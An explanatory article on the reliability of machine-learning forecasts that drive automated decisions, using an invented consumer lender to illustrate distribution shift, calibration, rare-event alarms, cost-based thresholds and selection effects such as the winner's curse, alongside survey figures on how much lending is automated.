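# How reliable are machine-learning forecasts that trigger decisions with little human review?

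## How a forecast becomes an automatic decision

A machine-learning *forecast* is an estimate of an outcome that nobody yet knows, made by a model fitted to past records. The estimate can be a number, a probability or a range. A model might forecast the chance that a borrower will default, how many days a patient will spend in hospital, or how many crates of milk a shop will sell next week. Many of these models use *structured data*, meaning data in fixed fields, such as tables of records or series of measurements over time.

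People used to read a forecast and then decide what to do. Organisations now often replace that last step with a rule, so that a number above or below a threshold triggers a payment, a refusal, an order or an alarm. A *decision pipeline* is the chain from input data through forecast and decision rule to action. An *automated decision* is an action that follows from the forecast by rule, without a person judging the case first (statutes define the term in their own ways). Removing the person saves time and money, but that person might have noticed that a particular forecast made no sense. How much losing this check matters depends on how often such forecasts fail, how they fail, and whether anything else in the organisation would catch the failure.

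In this invented example, a consumer lender receives 10,000 applications a month. A model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within twelve months, and the lender approves everyone whose estimate is below 5% and sends the money the same day. About 6,000 applicants pass, and about 2% of them, 120 people, default. The cutoff is 5% because the lender breaks even there. It earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,700 on one that defaults, so a loan to someone with default probability *p* earns an average of 300(1 − *p*) − 5,700*p* dollars, which is zero at *p* = 0.05. The loans made in a normal month earn about $1.08 million in total.

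### Four stages and their faults

The lender's pipeline has four stages: data, forecast, decision rule and action.

Faults in the data are often mundane. A credit bureau changes its file format and unknown debts arrive as zeros, or the application form starts asking for annual instead of monthly income. In either case, the model still returns an ordinary-looking number. Other faults arise when someone designing the model chooses which recorded outcome will represent what the lender cares about. If that outcome covers only the first twelve months of a loan, a borrower who stops paying in month fourteen counts as a success. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call this a mismatch between the target (what the model predicts) and the construct (what the organisation wants to know). One system they examine belongs to Upstart, a US company whose models assess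 loan applicants for banks and credit unions. They identify its construct as creditworthiness and its target as repayment or future salary.

At the forecast stage, the model can rank applicants' risk incorrectly, or it can rank them correctly but misjudge how high their risk is. If every estimate is half its true value, the safest applicant still looks safest, but applicants whose real risk is just under 10% now qualify under the 5% limit.

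The decision rule can fail even when the forecast is accurate. Suppose the lender's borrowing costs rise and its profit on a repaid loan falls from $300 to $180. The break-even default risk drops to about 3%. Until someone lowers the approval threshold from 5%, the lender loses money, on average, on applicants it approves with a forecast risk between 3% and 5%.

Finally, the action can go wrong, as when software pays out the same loan twice. It can also change the outcome being forecast. If a lender charges a high interest rate because a model estimated a high risk of default, that rate may push the borrower into default, an example of what theorists call *performative prediction*.

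Testing accuracy on old records would catch the bad ranking and, if someone looked for it, the wrong level, but it would miss most of the other problems. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make this limitation central to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They treat introducing a predictive model as a change of policy, which should be judged by its effect on decisions and then on outcomes. They observe that developers benchmark most such systems for predictive accuracy, and that no mechanism holds anyone to account for good results in use.

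### Who looks at the case

The same forecast can be used in three different arrangements. In an *advisory* one, a person sees the forecast and then makes the decision. A loan officer, for example, reads the file, sees "4.1%" and decides for herself. American judges work this way when they consult a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute in which over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions with such tools.

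In a *supervised* arrangement, the rule takes effect automatically and a person may intervene afterwards. The lender's software pays out the loans, and an analyst reviews a hundred of last week's approvals, handles complaints and has the authority to switch the system off. How useful her review is depends on what she can still undo. She can reopen a refusal, but money already paid out is hard to recover.

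In an *unattended* arrangement, nobody reviews individual cases. The lender sees only totals and discovers a fault when the totals look odd.

Many systems combine automatic decisions with human review. A lender might let the rule settle every estimate below 3% or above 8% and send the cases in between to an officer. Describing this system as having human oversight is accurate only for the cases sent to the officer. No one reviews the others, including any where the model is wrong with high confidence.

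The cost of human review pushes organizations towards unattended decisions. If an officer needs ten minutes per file, reviewing 10,000 applications a month takes nearly 1,700 hours, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people.

### Terms for a forecast and its errors

The lender fitted its model to *training data*, say the records of 200,000 past loans. It kept another 50,000 records out of the fitting as *held-out data*. The model's score on these is a better guide to how it will perform on new loans than its score on the training data.

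The *label* of a loan is its actual outcome, which the lender compares with the forecast to check it. *Label delay* is the time between the forecast and when the label is known. A default may show up after three months, but the lender cannot count a loan as good until the full year has passed. By the time every loan made in January has its label, the lender has made 72,000 more. The 4,000 applicants it refuses each month never get a label, so the lender cannot tell from its records whether the model is rejecting good borrowers.

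The *base rate* is how common an outcome is in the population to which an organisation applies the model, here 2% among the lender's borrowers. When the base rate is low, a model can be accurate but useless. One that predicted repayment for every borrower would be right about 98% of the time. Base rates can also differ sharply between the place where developers built a model and the place where an organisation uses it. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool whose developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some jurisdictions that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so thresholds that suited the original population lead courts to detain too many people.

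*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about three in a hundred of the borrowers it gives a 3% chance of default will default. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast ranges. If the lender forecasts between 100 and 140 defaults each month as a 90% range, the actual count should fall inside it in about nine months out of ten.

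*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. There are two main kinds. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the link from inputs to outcomes stays the same. This happens if the lender advertises at universities and attracts younger applicants with shorter credit histories, but a young applicant with a given record is as likely to repay as before. Under *concept shift*, the link changes. This happens if unemployment rises and people with the same incomes and debts default more often.

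Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly report to the US securities regulator, puts the company's macroeconomic index at about 1.50 on 30 June 2026. By the company's estimate, economic conditions added roughly 50% to the repayment risk of an unsecured personal loan, compared with a baseline of 1.0. An equal rise at the invented lender would increase monthly defaults from 120 to 180 and cut monthly profit from $1.08 million to $720,000, even though the applications would look the same.

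Three accuracy measures recur in the research. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting the average for every case. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, in the units of the outcome, such as days or dollars. Because AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, a lender whose estimates were all half the true risk would have the same AUC as if they were correct, but its threshold would let in borrowers with up to twice the risk it meant to accept.

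### Why a good average is not enough

A lender's overall default rate can look acceptable while the model's forecasts are wrong for one group of borrowers. Suppose 300 of the lender's 6,000 monthly loans start to come through a new broker, whose customers default at a rate of 12%, not the 2% the model predicts. Total defaults rise from 120 to 150 and the overall rate from 2% to 2.5%, which might pass for a slightly bad month. The lender loses $126,000 on the broker's customers alone. A loan officer reading those files might have noticed that many applicants gave the same employer and questioned it.

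In its filing, Upstart expects an equal investment in each quarterly batch of its personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 to meet a blended target return of about 10.8% a year. That average hides weaker batches, as the company expects five of the twelve to miss their targets. These are returns to investors, which depend on early repayment as well as default. Upstart attributes the better performance of later batches to more conservative underwriting, a steadier economy and improved models. The filing also illustrates label delay, because the company still describes returns on the oldest of these loans as a forecast three years after they were made.

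Averages also tend to count all errors equally. The invented lender loses nineteen times as much when it approves someone who defaults as it would have earned from someone who repaid. Two models that are right equally often can therefore produce very different profits.

A fault in an automated pipeline affects every application that meets the same condition, in the same way, until somebody stops it. Loan officers may well make more mistakes than a model does, but their mistakes vary from day to day. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey of AI in finance that includes the warning that errors become harder to detect, and may spread, as decision-making becomes more automated. The warning is an assessment rather than a measurement, but the lender's case shows how this could happen.

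A model that scores well on held-out data may also be unreliable in other ways. In work summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a Stanford team tested more than 500 models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on data like the training data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of data unlike anything in training, and calibration. Almost every change to training that improved one measure left the others unchanged. The main exception was pre-training, in which a developer starts from a model already fitted to a loosely related task. Pre-training improved reliability broadly but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. The models classified images, so the result should be applied to loan tables with some caution. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a lender can infer anything from an excellent AUC about its model's calibration, or about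 how the model will handle applicants of a new type.

Before an organisation lets a pipeline run by itself, it needs to know how often the pipeline is right, how bad its worst errors are, whether those errors occur together, how soon someone would notice them, and what the organisation could still reverse by then.

### How common such pipelines are

The clearest current figures come from the lending platform Upstart, which has an interest in them. Upstart states that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were "fully automated", down from 92% a year earlier. Announcing its third-quarter results that November, the company claimed "more than 90%" and reported 574,089 loans for the quarter (Upstart, 2026). A few years ago, according to Wang and colleagues, it claimed around three quarters.

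The 91% covers only loans that customers obtained, not refusals, and counts involvement only by Upstart's own staff. For personal loans, it covers the process from the first rate request to funding, but for car and home loans it stops at approval, because local rules and outside parties require human action before funding. The share also varies greatly by product. In its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart put it at just "more than one quarter" for home loans.

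Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports on a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator. In that survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. Most models served functions of low importance to the firm or its customers, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. These percentages can't be compared directly with Upstart's figures, because the survey counted AI uses rather than loans. If a bank had fifty AI systems and only one, which approved credit cards, was fully autonomous, it would report 2%, though that system might make most of the bank's decisions about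 customers.

The regulators' 2026 survey found that 86% of 196 respondents used AI, up from 75%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that both the respondents and the questions had changed, and that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. The survey's figures on autonomy cover AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. About 80% of firms had deployed agents, but Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. A model that triggers a decision when its forecast crosses a threshold need not count as an agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how many loans or claims British firms already decide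 by rule.

Outside lending, the evidence is patchier. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and compiled 47 cases in which a forecast about a person's future drives a decision about that person, in fields that include hiring, child protection and medicine. The developer of one system, Velogica, which is used in life insurance, claimed that human underwriters handled fewer than 5% of insurance applications. This evidence doesn't give a rate for the economy as a whole, but it shows that automated systems already make large numbers of consequential decisions without human review.

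### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such pipelines are reliable. Theory can establish which guarantees are possible and under what assumptions. Tests on held-out data measure how well a model forecasts past cases similar to those it was trained on, and studies of deployed systems record what happened after organisations began using them. Case reports can show that a failure occurs and how, but not how often. Experiments with reviewers measure how often people correct a wrong forecast, and tests of safeguards measure how often an alarm or a limit works in time.

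## What theory says about learning the future from past data

The standard guarantees in machine learning assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, where a distribution is the pattern of which cases occur, how often, and with what outcomes. If this assumption holds and cases are independent of one another, a lender can treat its held-out records as a random sample of the loans it will make next. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result in probability, then implies that the error rate on *n* held-out records is within √(ln 40 / 2*n*) of the error rate on future loans, with at least 95% probability. For the invented lender's 50,000 held-out records, that margin is about 0.6 percentage points.

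*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold when the old and new populations differ, so the standard guarantee fails too. Collecting more old records doesn't solve this. Five million would shrink the margin to 0.06 of a percentage point, but it would still be a margin around the old population's error rate.

The cases may also not be independent. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model to part of the records and tests it on the rest. Malik (2020) shows in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* that its results can be too optimistic when cases are linked in ways the model doesn't account for. If a household has taken out several loans, some may be used to fit the model and others to test it. The test then partly measures how well the model has memorised that household.

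### Three sources of error

Suppose that 2% of applicants with a certain income and credit history were defaulting when the lender collected its records. The model, fitted to a limited number of those records, estimates 2.5%. Unemployment then rises, and the true rate for such applicants becomes 3%.

Even a lender that knew the 3% exactly could not say which three applicants in a hundred will default. No model that uses only these inputs can remove this part of the error. Theorists call the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve with a given set of inputs the Bayes error. Other inputs might lower it. Bank balances, for example, might help the lender identify some of the three. In some systems the limit is stricter. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes chaotic dynamics, in which tiny errors grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. The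 paper recommends estimating the limit before paying for better models. If farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and that accuracy is possible only up to ten days ahead, money spent on monthly forecasts is wasted.

The gap between the model's 2.5% and the old true rate of 2% is an error of estimation, and more records would shrink it. It typically falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. (A model of too rigid a form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, has a further gap that extra records won't close.)

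The remaining part, from 2% to 3%, comes from change in the world. Writing *y* for the outcome, *f* for the forecast, *a* for the old rate and *b* for the new one, the whole error is

*y* − *f* = (*y* − *b*) + (*b* − *a*) + (*a* − *f*)

Here the change adds one percentage point and the estimation error takes away half a point, so the two partly cancel. More old records would have moved the model's estimate towards 2% and made its forecasts of the present less accurate.

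Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a formal upper bound on the error of models that sort cases into classes when they are applied to a new population. The error is at most the sum of four terms: the lowest error that any model of the chosen type could achieve on that population, the error added by learning from a finite sample, the change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and the change in the mix of inputs. Adding old records reduces only the finite-sample error.

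### A bound on error under shift

How much worse can a model get when the population changes? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answer with an upper limit. Let *h* be a rule that sorts applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers, S the old population (the "source") and T the new one (the "target"). Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

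εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

The left side is the rule's error rate on the new population, which the lender wants to know. The first term on the right, εₛ(*h*), is its error rate on the old population.

The divergence *d* measures how much the inputs have changed, counting only changes that matter to rules of the type the lender is using. Any two such rules disagree about some share of applicants, and that share can differ between the old population and the new one. The divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules.

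λ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two populations that any single rule of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no such rule does well on both, and the lender can't expect to find a good rule for the new population by studying only the old one.

The proof uses that best joint rule, *h*\*. On the new population, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½*d* higher than in the old population, where they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, with invented values of 4% for the old error, 6% for half the divergence and 5% for λ, the new error is at most 15%. The actual error could still be 4%, because the bound is an upper limit and is often loose.

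The lender can estimate the first two terms. Held-out records give the error on old applications. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues suggest mixing old and new applications and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the inputs have hardly changed in ways that rules of its type can detect. The test doesn't require outcomes, so the lender can run it the day the new applications arrive.

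λ depends on outcomes in the new population, which the lender does not yet have, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable". Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on measuring the divergence because they expect the link from inputs to outcomes to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter that moves from one email user to another, since people mostly agree about what spam is. It is a much less comfortable assumption for a lender going into a recession.

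### Reweighting old records

Under covariate shift alone, the old records still contain the right link from inputs to outcomes, but in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects the proportions. The lender gives each old record with inputs *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) / *p*ₛ(*x*)

where the top is how common such applicants are now and the bottom is how common they were in the old data.

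Suppose 90% of the invented lender's past borrowers had long credit histories and defaulted at a rate of 1.5%, while 10% had short histories and defaulted at 6.5%, for an overall rate of 2%. After the university advertising campaign, 40% of borrowers have short histories. The lender can weight each past long-history record by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each short-history record by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted default rate is 3.5%, so the lender can correct its forecast a year before it knows which new loans default. It can also use these weights to refit the model.

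The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 5,000 short-history records among the 50,000 held-out ones now carry 40% of the weight, and by a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted set is about as informative as 25,000 unweighted records. If only 50 of the old records had short histories, each would get a weight of 400, and one more or one fewer default among them would move the overall estimate by 0.8 of a percentage point. If there were none, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. The lender's own threshold creates a gap like this, because refused applicants never get labels.

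Reweighting can also do harm if the link has changed. Perhaps the old short-history borrowers were mostly experienced workers who had recently moved to the country, while the new ones are students, and the application form records neither fact. The old 6.5% is then a poor guide to the students, but the weighting makes the lender rely on it four times as heavily. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the available data may not reveal this danger. They construct pairs of tasks that look identical in that data, although reweighting significantly improves performance on one and dramatically worsens it on the other.

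Even if a lender knew that the link between applicants' data and repayment had not changed, it would still lack a general guarantee. According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, guarantees under pure covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge about the task or a prohibitively large training sample. These are worst-case results, so reweighting may still work well on a particular loan book, but the lender can't prove beforehand that it will.

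### Two worlds with the same inputs

The lender cannot detect concept shift from applications alone, as an example with two possible worlds shows. In both worlds, the lender records one fact about each applicant.

| Applicant | Share of applications | Outcome in world A | Outcome in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 50% | Repays | Defaults |
| Self-employed | 50% | Defaults | Repays |

The lender trained its model in world A, so it approves salaried applicants and refuses the self-employed. Overnight, world A turns into world B, where every loan the lender makes will default. The next morning's applications look exactly as they would have looked in world A, so any check that uses only the applications returns the same result in both worlds. If it raises an alarm in world B, it would also have raised one in world A, where nothing was wrong. Watching the model's forecasts doesn't help,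 because the model computes them from the applications.

The same argument applies to milder changes, such as a rise in the default rate from 2% to 3% among applicants who look the same as before, and using a more sophisticated statistic does not avoid it.

The example also shows that a lender relying on the Ben-David bound must assume λ is small, because it cannot measure λ. The inputs are identical in both worlds, so the divergence is zero. But a rule that is wrong about some share of applicants in world A is right about the same share in world B, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. λ, the lowest such total for any rule, is therefore 100%, and the bound does not rule out any error rate. A lender that calculated only the terms it could measure would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

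Labels, in this case whether each loan was repaid, can show whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. In the extreme example, one matured loan is enough. To tell a 3% default rate from a 2% one, the lender would need about 1,400 matured loans (for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm). It makes that many loans in a week but then has to wait a year for the outcomes. Early signs such as a missed first payment can shorten the wait, but only if they still predict default as they used to. Monitoring tools that compare new inputs with old ones help detect covariate shift and broken data feeds, but they can't show whether the relationship has changed without labels or a similar assumption.

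### Rare events

When an event is rare, even a good model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one loan application in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a lender uses a model with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of fraudulent applications) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of honest ones). Out of 100,000 applications, 100 are fraudulent and 99,900 are honest. The model flags 90 of the fraudulent applications and 4,995 of the honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the 5,085 flagged applications are fraudulent.

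In general, with base rate *r*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of alarms that are right is

*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

The share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate of fraud as well as the quality of the model. If the developer had tested the same alarm on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest applications, nearly 95% of its alarms would have been right. With one fraud in 1,000 applications and the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.91% for half the alarms to be right. An alarm that is right 2% of the time may be acceptable if it triggers a second check of an address. But if the pipeline refuses the application and closes the account, the lender does this to 55 honest people for each fraud it stops.

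Alarms for rare events are also hard to test. A held-out set of 10,000 applications would contain only about ten frauds. If the alarm catches nine of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to almost 100%.

Sometimes a test contains no failures. Say the lender runs its payment software on 3,000 test loans and it never pays the same loan twice. If the true rate of double payment is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The *rule of three* therefore says that after *n* cases with no event, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 loans with no double payment, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 loans, or 72 a year at the lender's volume. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the lender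 would need 300,000 test loans with no double payment.

### Forecasts from history alone

Many forecasts of demand, traffic or prices use only the past values of the series itself. In *Position*, a paper against universal forecasting models trained on series from many fields, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this inherently limits accuracy, because real systems are open to outside interventions, such as a policy change, that do not appear in the history. They cite an "Autoregressive Blindness Bound", credited to Zhijian Xu, Hao Wang and Qiang Xu (2024). According to this bound, a model that relies only on history has a minimum error that grows with the size and variance of the unobserved intervention.

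In a hypothetical example, a shop runs a promotion on one day in ten, chosen without regard to past sales, and sells 50 extra crates of milk on those days. A model that uses only past sales minimizes its squared error by adding 5 crates to the ordinary-day forecast every day. Its forecasts are then 5 crates too high on ordinary days and 45 too low on promotion days, which gives a root-mean-square error of 15 crates before counting ordinary noise. Ten more years of sales records would not reduce this error, because past sales do not help predict which days will have promotions.

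The limit applies only to the part of an intervention that a model cannot predict from past data. If the shop runs promotions every Friday, or whenever sales have dropped for a week, a model can learn the pattern from past sales and predict most of the effect.

Dai and colleagues use the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to show that identical histories can have different futures. They write that it could be a drifting share price or a controlled system settling towards a target of 10. The second case doesn't work, because their equation produces steps that shrink from the start, while the steps in the series are equal. The point still holds for a tank that gains a litre a minute, whose first five readings are the same whether its valve is set to close at five litres or at fifty.

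A more serious objection, which the paper itself raises, is that the bound is a tautology, because a model can't account for a variable it doesn't receive. The reply is that some developers hope a large enough model, trained on enough series, will learn a stand-in for all possible interventions, and that the bound rules this out for unique shocks. That seems right, but the paper contains no experiments, and its argument doesn't indicate how much of the error in, say, a supermarket's forecasts comes from such shocks. The paper also proposes measuring "time-to-recovery", the number of steps after a sudden change until a model's error returns to its earlier average. This measure suits automated pipelines, where wrong actions accumulate in the meantime, although under the definition given, one lucky forecast would count as recovery.

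The obvious remedy is to give the model the intervention as an input. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about future conditions from the randomness that remains once those conditions are fixed. Telling the model about tomorrow's promotion removes the uncertainty about that condition. The shop can do this for its own promotions, but not for a rival's.

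In a simple enough model, a forecaster can fully correct for an intervention whose effect is known. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) studies linear models in which each value depends on earlier ones. If an "additive" intervention has a known size, the forecaster adds one term to the forecast, and the expected error stays the same. Suppose a shop's expected sales tomorrow are 20 crates plus 0.8 times today's sales, and a permanent campaign directly adds 10 crates a day. Counting the carry-over from earlier days, the campaign raises expected sales by 10 crates on the first day, 18 on the second and 24.4 on the third, and the gain approaches 50. A "forcing" intervention is harder to correct for because it changes the model's coefficients, such as the 0.8 here. A forecaster who knows the new coefficient can forecast as well as before, but cannot estimate it from sales made before the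 change.

Real models have to learn an intervention's effect from examples, and real data make it hard to check whether they have. If the shop runs the promotion tomorrow, nobody observes what would have happened without it. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and set the effects of the interventions themselves, so they knew the right answer in every case. In each of 37,665 tasks, they gave a model a history containing past interventions, told it the next one, and asked for a forecast. They measured "skill", the percentage by which a model's error was lower than the error from repeating the last value.

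Every model did well when the next intervention repeated a past one, with skill between 48% and 85%. When the next intervention went beyond the range in the history, skill fell to between −7% and 50%. The best performer, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, dropped from 84.8% to 50.3%. XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method for structured data, dropped from 65.0% to 6.7%, and linear regression did worse than repeating the last value. Claude's skill fell from 75% when one input moved outside its past range to 19% when five did. Including more past interventions in the history raised its skill on unfamiliar ones from 24% to 58%.

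The unfamiliar interventions were extreme. They raised an input to between 13 and 20 times its normal value, whereas past ones had raised it to eight times, so a shop that offers a slightly deeper discount than usual might get much better forecasts. The scores also compare the model with a naive forecast, not with the same model without the input, so they do not isolate what the input contributed. Even so, supplying the intervention to the model is clearly not enough unless the past data include similar ones.

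### How often the world changes

All these results are conditional. They give the consequences if the population changes by a certain amount or an intervention of a certain size occurs, but they don't give the probability that either will happen next year. Two lenders with the same model and records would get the same value for every term they can calculate, even if only one of them is about to face a recession.

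Past data are less useful for estimating how often damaging shifts occur than their volume suggests. A lender with a million loans from fifteen years without a credit crisis has only fifteen observations for estimating how often crises occur, because a crisis affects all of a year's loans together. By the rule of three, the yearly chance of a crisis could be as high as 20% at 95% confidence (18% by the exact formula). Even that figure assumes that a crisis is equally likely every year, which is again an assumption that the future will resemble the past, applied to years instead of loans. Estimating how often damaging shifts occur requires evidence from later data and from systems in use.

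## What theory says about acting on forecasts automatically

What a wrong forecast costs depends on the rule that acts on it, and the usual rule is a threshold. The best place for the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a model gives an applicant a probability *p* of default. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive, since "positive" here means a predicted default, and it costs the lender C_FP. Approving someone who defaults is a false negative, and it costs C_FN. On average, refusing costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP and approving costs *p* × C_FN, so refusing is cheaper when

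*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. With the invented lender's costs of $300 for refusing a good borrower and $5,700 for lending to a defaulter, the formula gives the 5% cutoff that lender already uses. A second lender, which loses nine times as much by lending to a defaulter as by refusing a good borrower, should start refusing applicants at a 10% chance of default.

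The right threshold can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank deciding whether to approve card purchases gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $5,000 purchase if it is above 2.3%.

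Elkan also warns against careless accounting. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to any correct decision. He calls this contradictory, because refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The contradiction matters if the bank uses these costs to calculate its profit, but it doesn't change the threshold for refusing a loan, which is a one-in-six chance of default under either method of accounting.

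The formula requires the true probability, but the lender has only an estimate. Suppose the second lender's model scores a borrower at 8% when the true risk is 16%. The lender approves, at an expected loss of 0.16 × 9 = 1.44. Refusing would have had an expected loss of 0.84 × 1 = 0.84, so the wrong score costs the lender 0.60. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) shows that this kind of loss is at most the sum of the two costs times the distance from the true risk to the threshold, which here is 10 × 0.06 = 0.60. If the model had scored the borrower at 3% when the true risk was 6%, the forecast would have been wrong by the same proportion, but approving would still have been the right decision.

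A lender with a fixed threshold therefore needs good calibration only at that threshold. Elsewhere, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, the model only has to put cases on the correct side of it. If costs change and the lender moves its threshold, it also needs good calibration at the new one, which the lender may never have checked.

To correct for a change in the base rate, Elkan multiplies an applicant's odds of default by the new overall odds divided by the old. If the base rate rises from 2% to 3%, an applicant scored at 4% moves to 5.9%, which is past the first lender's cutoff. The correction assumes that defaulters and repayers each still resemble those in the past data. In a recession that puts people with long, clean records out of work, the new defaulters may look quite different from the old.

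### Selection on error

Acting on forecasts can select the cases in which they are wrong. Suppose a company buys houses at prices set by a model. The model's valuations are right on average, but each is equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low. The owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that. For houses worth $400,000, the company offers half the owners $420,000 and the other half $380,000. Only the owners offered $420,000 sell, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys, even though the model's average error would be zero in a test on held-out sales.

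Cutting every offer by 5% wouldn't rescue the company. Its higher offers would fall to $399,000, and nobody would sell. To make money, it needs owners who will take less than the full value, for example because they have to move quickly. Even that may not be enough. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes a game, devised by Samuelson and Bazerman in 1985, in which a buyer bids for a company worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to its owner. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid at or above it. If the value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the owner accepts a bid of 60 only when the company is worth 60 or less, which is 30 on average. The company is then worth 45 on average to the buyer, who has paid 60. Every positive bid loses a quarter of the price on average, even though the company is worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

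Human buyers make this mistake too. In one version of the game that *Cursed Rationalizability* analyses, a rational buyer bids 3.00 and one who ignores selection bids 3.56, but people in the experiment bid even more. Having a person approve each purchase therefore does not fix the problem by itself.

House-buying firms seem to know about the problem. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied "iBuyers", companies that use valuation models to make cash offers within hours (one of them, Zillow, decided to leave the business in November 2021). These firms paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes. They bought nothing in the quarter of the market hardest for a simple pricing model to value, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. This fits the theory, since owners know about things, such as a neighbour's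 neglected garden, that a pricing formula usually leaves out.

Selection can mislead an organisation even when the other side knows no more than it does. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, prove that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its actual value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) is about choosing among changes to language models, but it includes a calculation that applies equally to loans. Suppose a loan would lose $100 on average, and the lender's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $100. The lender approves the loan only if the estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the estimate is too high by $153 on average, so the loan appears to earn $53.

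Calibration protects the lender against this second kind of selection, because calibrated estimates are right on average at every level, including the levels that lead to approval. It doesn't protect the house buyer, because owners decide whether to sell using information the model lacks. And a model calibrated on past records may not be calibrated for the options it leads an organisation to choose.

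*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates the last point with a simulation of refugee placement. Several countries have used algorithms to send refugees to the cities where a model predicts they will find work. The paper applies a published algorithm to artificial data in which no placement rule could do better than chance, then evaluates it in the usual way, by using a model to estimate how people would have fared elsewhere. This evaluation showed a gain in employment of around 60%. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

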